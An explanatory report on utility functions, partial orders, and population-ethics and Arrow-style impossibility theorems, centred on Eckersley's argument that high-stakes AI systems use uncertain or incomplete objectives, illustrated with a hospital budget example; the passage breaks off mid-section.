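# Utility functions, impossibility theorems, and partial or uncertain orderings as objectives for AI systems

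## What is an objective function, and what could replace it?

An objective function assigns a number to every possible outcome so that a system can seek the outcome with the highest number. Most machine learning systems optimize such a function, which engineers may call a reward function or, when lower numbers are better, a loss function. A utility function is an objective function that represents an agent's preferences, including its preferences between risky options. Because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, an objective function ranks every pair of outcomes or treats them as equally good, even when thoughtful people have no view on how they compare. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued that this is a defect in decisions about human lives, and that designers should use objectives that leave some comparisons open or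 uncertain.

### A weighted sum at work

Suppose a health authority must choose one of four hospital budget plans. It cares about length of life, quality of life, and fairness between its regions, and its analysts give each plan a score from 0 to 100 on each objective (the scores here are invented). The Central plan puts the specialists in one large city hospital, the Regional plan spreads them across outlying districts, the Split plan does some of each, and the Renovation plan repairs the existing city building. The last two columns show each plan's total under two sets of percentage weights for length, quality, and fairness.

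| Plan | Length | Quality | Fairness | Total at 50/20/30 | Total at 60/20/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 80 | 40 | 30 | 57 | 62 |
| Regional | 50 | 60 | 70 | 58 | 56 |
| Split | 60 | 45 | 45 | 52.5 | 54 |
| Renovation | 70 | 40 | 10 | 46 | 52 |

Scalarisation is the common practice of turning several objectives into one number. One way to do this is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. *Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA)* (YHEC, 2016), a short guide from the York Health Economics Consortium, describes how decision makers in health care weight their criteria, score the options on each, and compare summary scores. The planning software of a self-driving car does much the same with safety, comfort and progress. Engineers tune those weights on test scenarios, and according to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025), nobody claims that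 the result is a defensible ethical judgement about who should bear which risk.

In the example, the weights determine the winner. Moving ten percentage points of weight from fairness to length turns a narrow win for Regional into a clear win for Central. The sum also fixes an exchange rate. At 50/20/30, three points of length are worth exactly five points of fairness, whether the authority starts from a fairness score of 5 or of 90. The sum also assumes what decision analysts call preferential independence, which Morton writes in *Multiattribute value elicitation* has a "critical underpinning role" for the whole method. Many sensible committees would violate this assumption, because they would trade length for quality at one rate when every region is well served and at another when one region has almost nothing.

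### Complete rankings and partial orders

A ≽ B means "A is at least as good as B". Two properties of this relation matter for everything that follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives their standard definitions.

- Completeness: for any two outcomes A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. If both hold, A and B are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

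An ordering with both properties is a complete ranking, also called a total order. The column of totals at 50/20/30 produces one: Regional, Central, Split, Renovation. (Mathematicians often reserve "total order" for rankings without ties between distinct outcomes. Nothing here turns on that.)

An objective function always produces a complete and transitive ranking, because the ordering of numbers is complete and transitive. Conversely, a preference ordering can be represented by a function u, with u(A) greater than u(B) exactly when A is better than B, only if it is both. Some orderings that meet both conditions still have no such function, such as one the economist Gérard Debreu constructed in 1954, in which one objective takes absolute precedence over another. Anyone who gives a machine an objective function therefore assumes completeness, knowingly or not.

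A partial order is transitive but need not be complete. The simplest one in the example comes from Pareto dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Central dominates Renovation because it is equal on quality and better on length and fairness, so we can rank the two without weighting the objectives. Pareto dominance does not rank Central, Regional and Split against one another, because each is better than each of the others on at least one objective. An option is Pareto-optimal if no available option dominates it.

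Weighted sums and dominance are partly consistent. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) restates the classical result that maximizing a weighted sum with strictly positive weights always picks a Pareto-optimal option.

The converse fails for Split. The average of Central and Regional is 65, 50 and 50, which beats Split on all three objectives, so under any positive weights Central or Regional (or both) outscores Split. A committee that wanted a moderate plan could therefore never select Split by adjusting the weights. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) states the general result that weighted sums recover only those Pareto-optimal points that lie on the convex hull, the outer boundary formed by drawing straight lines between options. This is one reason to wait longer before combining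 objectives. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and Whiteson, 2014) describes three scenarios in which converting to a single objective is impossible, infeasible or undesirable.

Wang describes a real case, a simulation study of American liver allocation in which Bertsimas and colleagues tried hundreds of configurations. Each configuration produces a complete ranking of patients. One, for example, scores patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. The researchers recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions and transport distance for the configurations, instead of ranking them by a single number. They then identified the dominated configurations and left the choice among the rest to the policy community.

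### Incomparable, equal or unknown

That neither Central nor Regional dominates the other does not show that neither is better. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake: each option is better in some respect, so neither dominates, and anyone can rank them. Two options are incomparable only when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. (Many philosophers, Wang among them, use "incommensurable" for this.)

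The usual way to tell incomparability from equality is the small-improvement test. Suppose the committee has studied Central and Regional and judges neither better. Now take Central+, which is identical to Central except for one more point on length of life.

1. Central+ is better than Central.
2. If Central and Regional were equally good, Central+ would therefore be better than Regional, by transitivity.
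3. But the committee, looking at Central+ and Regional, still finds neither better.
4. So Central and Regional were not equally good. Since neither was better, they are incomparable.

If two options are truly tied, any improvement to one should make it the better choice. In 1986 the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist are not tied in this way, because a slightly better legal career would not therefore beat the musical one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, R. Duncan Luce had already published a version of the argument for preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

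Ignorance also differs from incomparability. If the committee hesitates because it does not know how many lives the city hospital would save, better data could settle the choice, and there may be exactly one right answer. If the options are incomparable, even perfect forecasts would not let the committee rank them. Wang's example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. He could have known exactly what each choice would bring and still have found neither better.

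Not everyone accepts that the test establishes so much. Its weak point is step 3, since failing to see that Central+ is better is compatible with its being better. Donald Regan has defended the view that one of the three ordinary relations (better, worse, equally good) always holds and that we sometimes cannot tell which. *The small improvement argument* (2008) presses another objection: "better than" may be vague in the way "bald" is, and the test does not separate vagueness from incomparability. Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, discusses a further possibility, that such options stand in a fourth positive relation, being "on a par". (On the definition used here, options on a par count as incomparable.)

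The objections seem right that the test excludes equality only if the judgement in step 3 is true, not merely the best the committee can manage. The dispute also matters for design. If a correct complete ranking exists but people do not know it, a system can reasonably assign probabilities to the possible rankings. If no such ranking exists, those probabilities do not refer to anything, and a partial order describes the situation better. Current training data rarely help to decide between these readings. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), developers generally align AI systems using preference data in which people must pick one of two alternatives and cannot answer "incomparable".

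The lack of a common unit for the three objectives does not by itself make the plans incomparable. Chang points out that things can lack a common unit and still be ranked, as items on a list of priorities are. Central is better than Renovation although nobody has said what a year of life is worth in units of fairness. Comparisons are also always made in some respect, so Central and Regional may be incomparable overall but comparable on length of life. In Wang's example, one shopper may be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, while another has no preference and is not indifferent either. Both shoppers are considering the same fruit, so the difference lies in their preferences between the bundles.

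So a list of objectives does not tell a designer where the gaps in a ranking lie. One way to find them is to use a model by Hájek and Rabinowicz, which Wang adopts, in which two options are incomparable when it is permissible to prefer either. Say the committee regards every weighting from 50/20/30 to 60/20/20 as defensible. Central beats Regional on some of these weightings and loses on others, so the two are incomparable. Central beats Renovation on all of them. With one extra point for length, Central+ still trails Regional by 57.5 to 58 at 50/20/30, so these two are also incomparable, as the small-improvement test requires. Three extra points would raise Central's score there to 58.5 and make it win on every defensible weighting, so a large enough improvement can make incomparable options comparable.

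### Eckersley's argument

Eckersley worked at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. His paper is subtitled "or why your AGI should not have a utility function" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Amanda Askell presented an early version as a poster at NIPS 2017, a large machine learning conference. The paper went online in December 2018, and Eckersley presented it at the SafeAI workshop in 2019. He credited the late Aaron Swartz with inspiring the work and making the first attempt at the question, and Toby Ord with many conversations and a detailed framing of the problem.

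Eckersley's argument starts from theorems in population ethics which show that every complete ranking of populations violates some requirement that most people find compelling. He concluded that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not use objective functions "in the strict mathematical sense". He objected to the complete ranking, not to goals as such, and called such a ranking an ethical "type error", the programmer's term for using one kind of value where another is required.

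Self-driving cars were not his main concern. A car that foresees a choice between two disasters, and could not have avoided the choice earlier, is in his view a tiny part of the problem. He had in mind systems whose ordinary work involves such trade-offs:

- autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons;
- risk assessment algorithms in criminal justice;
- decision support in high-stakes bureaucracies, such as the allocation of doctors' time, laboratory tests and money in a medical system;
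- open-ended autonomous AI that takes important actions without its designers' input.

Public bodies already combine some objectives into a single number. Britain's National Health Service uses the quality-adjusted life year, which multiplies years of life by their quality and so merges the first two objectives of the hospital example. Eckersley held that the theorems apply equally to that metric and to any AI system that implements it.

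That is a bigger step than it looks, because the theorems he cites compare populations of different sizes, and a hospital plan that only changes who gets treated first is not obviously such a case. He could reply that medical allocation affects fertility, and therefore who will exist. He also thought similar conflicts were likely among almost any competing goods, including freedom, knowledge and fairness, and pointed to then-recent impossibility results about fairness. But he did not prove that such conflicts arise among competing goods in general.

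Eckersley then considered five responses to the theorems. The first is that the stakes are low for present systems, but he answered that the same tensions already arise in small bureaucratic decisions. The second is to let a system learn its objective from people, but the theorems still apply if it learns a complete ranking. The third is to look for better trade-offs between the objectives, though he argued that even elaborate formulas contain some version of the exchange-rate problem. The fourth is to accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, which he thought irresponsible while people disagree so much about which to accept. The fifth, which he favoured, is to build explicit uncertainty into the objective.

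He gave this last response two forms and proved, for each, the minimum amount of uncertainty that the theorems require. With a partial order, the health authority's system could report that Central is better than Renovation but that it has no ranking of Central against Regional. With a probability distribution over complete rankings, it could report a 70% probability that Central is better than Regional and a 30% probability that Regional is better.

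## Which theorems say that no ranking of outcomes is acceptable?

The theorems behind Eckersley's argument come from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. (Kenneth Arrow's better-known theorem is instead about combining many people's rankings into one.) "Welfare" here means how good a life is for the person living it. A life with positive welfare is worth living, a life with zero welfare is neutral, and a life with negative welfare is worse than neutral.

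### Total and average welfare

The most obvious objective function for populations adds up everyone's welfare. Ten billion people at welfare 100 have a total of one trillion. Two trillion people at welfare 1 have a total of two trillion, so this function ranks their outcome higher, even though their lives are barely worth living. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

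*Future Generations* (Arrhenius 2000) traces the point to Henry Sidgwick, who saw in the nineteenth century that a utilitarian should want the population to keep growing after average happiness starts to fall, as long as the total still rises. Parfit chose ten billion because about five billion people were alive when he wrote. He expected many readers to think that extra people add value to a small population, but that this value had already reached its limit at that size.

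Average welfare avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because an average of 1 is lower than an average of 100. But a system maximizing average welfare would sometimes create one tortured person rather than a thousand happy ones. Suppose 1,000 people have welfare 100. If 1,000 more people join them at welfare 90, the average falls to 95. If one person joins them whose life is torture, at welfare −100, the average falls only to about 99.8. Eckersley notes that average welfare fails "dramatically" here, because the happy newcomers can be almost as well off as everyone else.

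### The mere addition paradox

Parfit's mere addition paradox suggests that no other formula will fix these failures, because the judgements that a formula should match conflict with one another. Arrhenius opens with a simplified version that compares three futures (the names are this report's).

- Small: a sizeable population, all with very high welfare.
- Mixed: equally many people with very high welfare, plus a vast number of others whose lives are poor but worth living.
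- Crowded: about as many people as in Mixed, all with poor lives, but better ones than the poor lives in Mixed. Total and average welfare are both higher than in Mixed.

Most people judge Small better than Crowded. Mixed does not seem worse than Small, since it only adds lives worth living. Crowded does not seem worse than Mixed either, since the worst-off gain more in total than the best-off lose, and everyone ends up equal. But if the last two judgments are right, Crowded should not be worse than Small.

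That last inference is invalid if some options are incomparable, because "not worse than" then need not be transitive. In the hospital example, Central was not worse than Regional, and Regional was not worse than Central+, yet Central was worse than Central+. Someone could accept all three judgements about the futures and also hold that Mixed is incomparable with the other two.

### A cycle of four populations

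Arrhenius proved a version without this gap, and Eckersley presents it as the simplest theorem of its kind. It has four conditions, each of which applies when other things are equal.

- Quality: at least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- Dominance Addition: making everyone in a population better off, while also adding people with lives worth living, does not make the outcome worse.
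- Inequality Aversion: take any number of well-off people, any lower welfare level, and any level in between. If enough people live at the lower level, moving everyone to the level in between is at least as good as keeping the inequality.
- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, one of them is perfectly equal, and everyone in it has higher welfare than anyone in the other, then it is better.

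Now consider four populations.

| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Q | 10 people at 101 and 1,990 at 1 | 3,000 | 1.5 |
| R | 2,000 people at 2 | 4,000 | 2 |
| S | 2,000 people at 3 | 6,000 | 3 |

1. Q is not worse than P, by Dominance Addition. The original ten people each gain a point, and the 1,990 newcomers have lives worth living.
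2. R is at least as good as Q, by Inequality Aversion. Ten people lose 99 points each, and 1,990 people gain one point each.
3. S is better than R, by Egalitarian Dominance.
4. P is at least as good as S, by Quality.

Steps 2 and 3 imply that S is better than Q. Since P is at least as good as S, P is also better than Q. But step 1 rules that out, provided "better" and "worse" have their usual meanings, so anyone who accepts the four conditions must either contradict themselves or give up transitivity.

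The proof never assumes that every pair of populations is comparable. Calling P and Q incomparable would not help, because steps 2 to 4 already make P better than Q. (Whether gaps elsewhere in the cycle help is a separate question.)

The numbers are only examples of "very high" welfare and "large enough" populations. A reader who thinks that ten people at 100 could never match 2,000 people at 3 can start with ten billion people at a million instead. If 1,990 small gains seem too few to justify the loss to the ten, the reader can add more people to Q, R and S. Step 4 still holds, because Quality requires a population P that is at least as good as S whatever the size of S. The proof also uses only the order of the welfare levels, so it holds even if adding up welfare makes no sense.

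Total and average welfare each rank the four populations consistently, but each violates one condition. From best to worst, total welfare ranks them S, R, Q, P, which violates Quality. Average welfare ranks them P, S, R, Q, which violates Dominance Addition because Q ranks below P even though the ten people in P are better off in Q and everyone in Q has a life worth living.

Arrhenius did not think this was his strongest theorem, and said he had found reasons to dispute some of its conditions. Dominance Addition is the most open to dispute, because its appeal rests mainly on the thought that adding lives worth living does not seem bad. Someone who avoids the mere addition paradox by holding that such additions can be bad will think the 1,990 newcomers make Q worse, and has no particular reason to think that one extra point for each of ten people makes up for it.

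### Theorems with weaker requirements

Eckersley gave first place to another theorem that Arrhenius published in 2000. It shows that every complete ranking of populations leads to at least one of six unwelcome conclusions:

- The Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very happy people, a much larger population with lives barely worth living is better.
- The Sadistic Conclusion: adding a few horribly tortured people can be better than adding many people with lives worth living.
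- The Very Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion: for any population of two or more equally happy people, there is a better one of the same size with less total welfare and more inequality.
- Anti-Dominance: one population can be better than another of the same size even though each of its members is less happy than their counterpart.
- Anti-Addition: adding a group of people can be bad when adding a larger and worse-off group would be better.
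- Extreme Priority: no number of excellent lives can make up for one person's fall from a life barely worth living to one slightly worse than neutral.

Ranking outcomes by total welfare leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, and ranking them by average welfare leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. A rule that always favours the worst-off person leads to Extreme Priority.

A few philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, so this theorem is no obstacle for them. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, therefore proved a theorem that does not require avoiding it. The theorem instead requires slightly more than avoiding what he calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. For example, ten people at welfare 100 have a total welfare of 1,000, while a population of ten people in agony at −100 and 3,000 people at 1 has a total of 2,000, so the second population is better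 on total welfare. With enough extra lives at welfare 1, the same is true for any number of sufferers and any depth of suffering. A person could accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still reject this one, for instance because they think suffering matters more than happiness.

The 2011 theorem keeps Egalitarian Dominance and adds four other conditions:

- General Non-Extreme Priority: lifting enough people from barely positive to very high welfare makes up for a slight loss to one person, however well or badly off that person is.
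- Non-Elitism: if one person suffers a slight loss, raising enough worse-off people to that person's new level makes up for it.
- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of lives at some negative level such that adding any number of people with lives worth living is at least as good as adding those bad lives.
- Weak Quality Addition: whatever population already exists, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

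Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* shortens the proof to a few lines. The shorter proof starts with some excellent lives and a large group of people at welfare 3, which is barely positive.

1. Lower part of the large group to terrible lives and lift the rest to excellent ones. If the lifted part is big enough, this is at least as good as the starting point, by many applications of General Non-Extreme Priority.
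2. Replace the terrible lives with a vast number of people at welfare 1 and 2. This is at least as good again, by Weak Non-Sadism.
3. Bring everyone to welfare 2. With enough people at welfare 1, this is at least as good again, by many applications of Non-Elitism.
4. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. This is better, by Egalitarian Dominance.

The resulting vast population at welfare 3 is better than the starting population. Both populations contain the original large group at welfare 3, so adding a vast number of barely good lives to that group is better than adding the excellent ones. Repeating the trade in step 1 puts terrible lives in the better addition too, which contradicts Weak Quality Addition.

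Thomas also found a mistake in the original proof. Arrhenius had let the amount of suffering in Weak Quality Addition vary with the existing population, but the proof needs one amount that works for every existing population. The repair makes the condition slightly stronger. Thomas thinks the conclusion that the stronger condition rules out is almost as repugnant as the original one, so the repair weakens the theorem only a little.

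Weak Non-Sadism is harder to reject than Dominance Addition, but a similar doubt applies to it. Someone who thinks enough drab lives can spoil an excellent population must think those lives can do great damage, perhaps more than a limited number of terrible lives would.

### The assumption of small steps

Steps 1 and 3 of that proof rely on repeated slight losses. Thomas's example of a slight loss is the welfare a person gets from eating one gram of chocolate. The proof assumes that a finite series of such losses can lead from a splendid life to a terrible one. Philosophers call this assumption finite fine-grainedness.

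Arrhenius defended it by doubting that welfare could differ by arbitrarily small amounts. He also argued that even if it could, one could pick out a finite series of closely spaced levels and apply the proof to those.

Carlson (2015) showed in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics* that this defence fails. His counterexample represents each welfare level by a pair of numbers. The first number has lexical priority, which means that the level with the larger first number is higher, and the second number matters only when the first numbers are equal. If a slight difference in welfare changes only the second number, the series (0, 1), (0, 2), (0, 3) and so on never reaches (1, 0).

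The first number in each pair could measure higher goods such as autonomy, love and meaning, and the second could measure lower goods such as mild pleasure. A thought experiment by the philosopher Roger Crisp makes this reading attractive. A soul waiting to be born can choose the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will die at 77, or the life of an oyster that feels a faint, pleasant warmth and can live as long as the soul likes. Many people think that each extra day makes the oyster's life a little better, but that no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's.

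To see how this affects the theorems, suppose the ten people in P have welfare (5, 0) and the ten best-off people in Q have (6, 0). Everyone else has only lower goods, with welfare (0, 1) in Q, (0, 2) in R and (0, 3) in S. We add up each kind of good separately and compare the totals for higher goods first.

| Population | Higher goods | Lower goods | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 0 | 2 |
| Q | 60 | 1,990 | 1 |
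| R | 0 | 4,000 | 4 |
| S | 0 | 6,000 | 3 |

This ranking satisfies Quality, Dominance Addition and Egalitarian Dominance, but violates Inequality Aversion, because R is worse than Q. However, Inequality Aversion now requires ten people to lose all their autonomy and love so that others can each have a little more mild pleasure, and it is no longer obvious that enough small pleasures would justify this. Thomas makes the same point about losses that are "categorically more important" than the gains. One can derive Inequality Aversion from Non-Elitism by lowering the ten people's welfare one slight step at a time, but only with the assumption that the lexical view denies.

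The lexical view avoids the 2011 theorem more cleanly, because it satisfies all five conditions as stated in words. A slight loss never takes a higher good away from anyone, so repeated slight losses never turn an excellent life into a terrible one. Carlson concludes that the theorems do not show an acceptable ranking to be impossible, and Thomas published a similar way to avoid the impossibility in 2018.

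It is harder to say whether welfare has this structure. Autonomy and love seem to come in degrees, and a life with slightly less of either seems only slightly worse. Defenders can answer that some goods may count for much more in combination, so a life with all of them is far better than a life that lacks one.

An argument from pain is harder for them to answer. Suppose one second of a splendid life is made slightly more painful, then another second, and so on, with the life lengthened where necessary. Enough of these changes produce a life of almost constant agony, though each seems to make at most a slight difference. A defender has to say that at some point one more second of pain causes a sharp loss, perhaps by making friendship impossible. That could happen, but severe pain seems to reduce a person's capacity for friendship gradually.

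### Small risks instead of small losses

In 2021 the philosopher Elliott Thornley found a way to prove versions of the theorems without taking a position on the structure of welfare. Even if welfare has gaps that no series of slight losses can cross, the probability of a loss can rise in small steps. He therefore replaced conditions about slight losses with conditions about slight increases in risk.

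Suppose Anna has a life with autonomy, and the next level down is a life of mild pleasure without it. A defender of lexical priority denies that any number of small pleasures for others could make up for Anna dropping to that level. Thornley's version of Non-Elitism requires only that some tiny increase in the risk of her dropping is worth accepting if enough worse-off people gain.

Suppose the increase is one in a million, and gains for 1,000 people make up for it. Repeating the trade raises Anna's risk to two in a million and brings the number of people who gain to 2,000. After a million rounds, Anna is certain to suffer the loss and a billion people have gained. Each round leaves things at least as good as the one before, so by transitivity small gains for a billion people make up for Anna's certain loss. This restores the original condition across the gap, and with it the contradiction.

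The increase can be far smaller than one in a million, as long as a finite number of increases adds up to certainty. Thornley's example is 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>. If a coin with that chance of landing heads had been flipped a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, the chance of even one head would be less than 1 in 10<sup>73</sup>. To avoid the rebuilt theorems, a defender of lexical priority has to either refuse even this risk to one person, whatever amount of lower goods others would gain, or reject transitivity for risky options.

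That is hard to accept. People who drive to the beach accept a much larger risk of disaster for a modest pleasure, and few would call them irrational. The risky version is also closer to real decisions. A minister deciding whether to make childcare cheaper cannot know exactly who will be born under either policy, so both options are gambles over populations.

The condition has to hold in every round, so a defender who thinks certainty has special importance could still refuse the last trade, in which Anna loses her final one-in-a-million chance of keeping her autonomy. But they would need to explain why that trade is wrong when the one before it, which left Anna almost no chance, was acceptable.

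### Do other goods produce the same conflicts?

Eckersley traces the theorems to a conflict between maximizing total welfare, maximizing average welfare, and avoiding suffering. He expects other goods to conflict in the same way, and thinks the only reason most of the known theorems concern welfare is that researchers have studied it mathematically for more than a century.

The four populations give some reason for caution. Quality and Dominance Addition compare populations of different sizes. Inequality Aversion and Egalitarian Dominance compare populations of the same size, and total welfare satisfies both, so these conditions don't contradict one another when the number of people is fixed. Having several goods doesn't by itself create a contradiction either. The weighted sum in the hospital example combines three goods and still ranks outcomes consistently.

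The theorems also do not show that such paradoxes are a practical problem. Arrhenius wrote that showing this would take extensive work in economics, history, environmental science and other fields, and he did not attempt it. Eckersley's wider claim remains a conjecture until someone extends the theorems to freedom or knowledge. That would mean finding requirements about those goods that people hold as firmly as the ones in the existing theorems, and then deriving a contradiction from them.

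## Does Arrow's theorem apply to machines that weigh objectives?

Eckersley set aside Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem, although it might seem to prove his conjecture about goods other than welfare, because it covers options of any kind and does not depend on population size. He thought it results from two constraints that may not apply to AI systems: different people's preferences cannot be compared, and a voting system must give people no reason to lie. He was right that the theorem depends on the first constraint, but the second belongs to a different theorem.

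### Five conditions and a circle

Arrow asked how to combine several people's rankings of the same options into one ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their standard modern form.

- Unrestricted Domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social Ordering: the result is always a complete ranking, perhaps with ties.
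- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
- Non-Dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others prefer.
- Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives: the collective order of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.

Arrow proved that with at least three options and two voters, no rule meets all five. The table shows how the trouble arises.

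| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

The obvious rule is to compare the options two at a time and follow the majority. A beats B by 65% to 35%, because the first and third groups prefer it. B beats C by 75% to 25%, and C beats A by 60% to 40%. Whichever option the voters choose, a majority would rather have another one. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though every voter has a consistent ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

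Majority rule meets every condition except Social Ordering, and Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can meet them all. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, proved a stronger version. Any rule that compares every pair of options and meets the other four conditions will, for some combination of individual rankings, produce a cycle that runs through all the options, however many there are. Such a cycle leaves no winner, whereas a cycle of only three options could still leave a fourth that beats them all.

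### People or criteria as voters

The "voters" need not be people. In the hospital example, length of life, quality of life and fairness each give a ranking of the four plans, and the authority wants one ranking from the three. Arrow himself co-wrote a book in 1986 that applied his framework to industrial decisions with several criteria. (The voters could also be the people whose judgements developers use to train a system, or rival moral theories.)

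The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that moral criteria are unlike voters. A voter could have had different preferences, but a criterion such as fairness can rank a given set of options in only one way. If so, Unrestricted Domain is unnecessary, because nobody needs a rule that works for every combination of rankings.

This is persuasive for a single decision whose consequences are known, but a hospital system works with forecasts. If new data show that the outlying districts cannot recruit surgeons, Regional may drop below Split on quality of life, even though the definition of quality of life has not changed. A designer who chooses the rule before the data arrive needs one that works for many combinations of rankings, though not necessarily all.

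Other versions of the theorem apply to one fixed combination of rankings. They replace Independence with the requirement that if the voters divide in the same way over one pair of options as over another, the collective ranking must treat the two pairs alike. This requirement is easy to reject when the voters are criteria, such as length and fairness. A plan that gains 30 points of length and loses one point of fairness divides the criteria in the same way as a plan that gains one point of length and loses 30 points of fairness. Few people would think the two cases deserve the same answer.

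### Where the common scale comes from

Arrow's framework takes only rankings as inputs, so it leaves out how much better one option is than another. Arrow thought that even if we could measure the strength of each person's preferences, adding one person's utility to another's would make no sense. A machine usually has numbers to work with, so the theorem may seem not to apply to it.

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that Arrow's theorem still holds when we can measure the strength of each voter's preferences but can't compare it between voters. Suppose we measure each voter's utilities as we measure temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where the zero point and the size of a degree are arbitrary. We can then say that one voter's preference for A over B is twice as strong as the same voter's preference for B over C, but not whether it is stronger than another voter's preference. A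 rule that respects this limit must give the same ranking when someone changes the units of one voter's scale and leaves the others alone.

Arrow's theorem no longer applies if we can compare utilities between voters. If we can compare the sizes of their gains and losses, a rule can add them up, as utilitarians do. If we can compare how well off voters are, a rule can favour the worst-off, as the philosopher John Rawls proposed.

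In the hospital example, Regional beats Central by 58 to 57 at weights of 50/20/30. If the analysts had marked fairness out of 50 instead of 100, the scores would contain the same information about fairness, but Central would win by 52.5 to 47.5. Doubling the weight on fairness would restore the old result. The common scale is therefore the exchange rate between length and fairness, which depends on both the weights and the units. Somebody has to choose that rate, because better measurement of length or fairness would not reveal it.

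Eckersley is therefore right about systems that use a weighted sum. Arrow's theorem does not show that their rankings are impossible. But neither it nor John Harsanyi's theorem in favour of adding up utilities supports any particular set of weights.

When the voters are people, the scale is harder to justify. A designer could give everyone's best available option 100 points and everyone's worst zero. Someone choosing between treatment and death would then count for no more than someone choosing between two appointment times. This method also breaks Independence. If a new option is much worse for one person than the other options are, the gaps between that person's scores for the other options shrink, which can change the collective order of two old options.

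Voters can give the options grades instead of numbers. In 2007 Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki showed that a rule based on grades rather than rankings can meet all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. One such rule orders the options by their median grade. Suppose the second and third groups in the table each grade their first choice good, their second acceptable and their third poor. If the first group grades A excellent, B good and C poor, B wins with a median of good, since A and C each have a median of acceptable. If the first group grades more strictly, giving A good, B acceptable and C poor, all three options tie at acceptable.

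Every voter has the same ranking in both cases, so the result depends on what the first group means by "good". Balinski and Laraki insist that voters must share a common language of grades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if people's standards may differ very widely, their grades contain no more information than their rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

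### Independence and strategic voting

Eckersley's other constraint, incentive compatibility, means that no voter can gain by misreporting a preference. None of Arrow's five conditions requires this. In a separate theorem, Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) showed that if a rule picks one winner and at least three options can win, either the rule has a dictator or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting.

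The two theorems are easy to confuse because many rules have both problems. With three options, for example, the Borda count gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for each last place. With 100 voters divided as in the table, B gets 110 points, A gets 105 and C gets 85. Now suppose ten voters in the first group falsely report the ranking A, C, B. B drops to 100, C rises to 95, and A wins with 105.

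The lie worked, so the Borda count rewards strategic voting. It also violates Independence, because no ballot changed the order of A and B, yet their collective order changed.

The political scientist Iain McLean argued for Independence by warning that voting without it is open to "gross manipulability". This argument does not apply to criteria inside a machine, because they do not vote strategically. But Independence can matter even when there is no strategic voting.

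Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found an example in rankings of language models. They averaged each model's rank on accuracy, speed and length of output for a set of history questions. Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until they added Llama 2 to the list, which reversed the order even though neither model's scores had changed. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 exam subjects they examined. A buyer relying on this kind of ranking could choose a different product because someone had listed a third one that nobody would buy.

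Independence is still a strong condition. The political scientist Gerry Mackie used the 2000 American presidential election to argue that it excludes relevant information. Under independence, the collective ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush can't depend on what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the same ballot. Those opinions could indicate how strongly voters felt about the choice between Gore and Bush. A voter who ranks several candidates between the two probably cares more about the difference than a voter who ranks them next to each other.

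Rules that break Independence also differ in how often they do so. In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) used data from 1,070 Scottish local elections to measure how much the order of the other candidates changed when one was removed. The Borda count was the most stable of the five rules they tested. A designer who can tolerate some reversals could therefore give up Independence and keep a complete ranking.

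### Rankings with gaps

Eckersley's partial orders instead give up completeness, which is part of Social Ordering.

Gibbard had tried a related change in 1969. He kept completeness but required only "better than" to be transitive, not "equally good". The result is then an oligarchy, a group whose unanimous preference always prevails, with Arrow's dictator as the one-member case. Each member can also prevent the collective ranking from putting an option above one that the member prefers.

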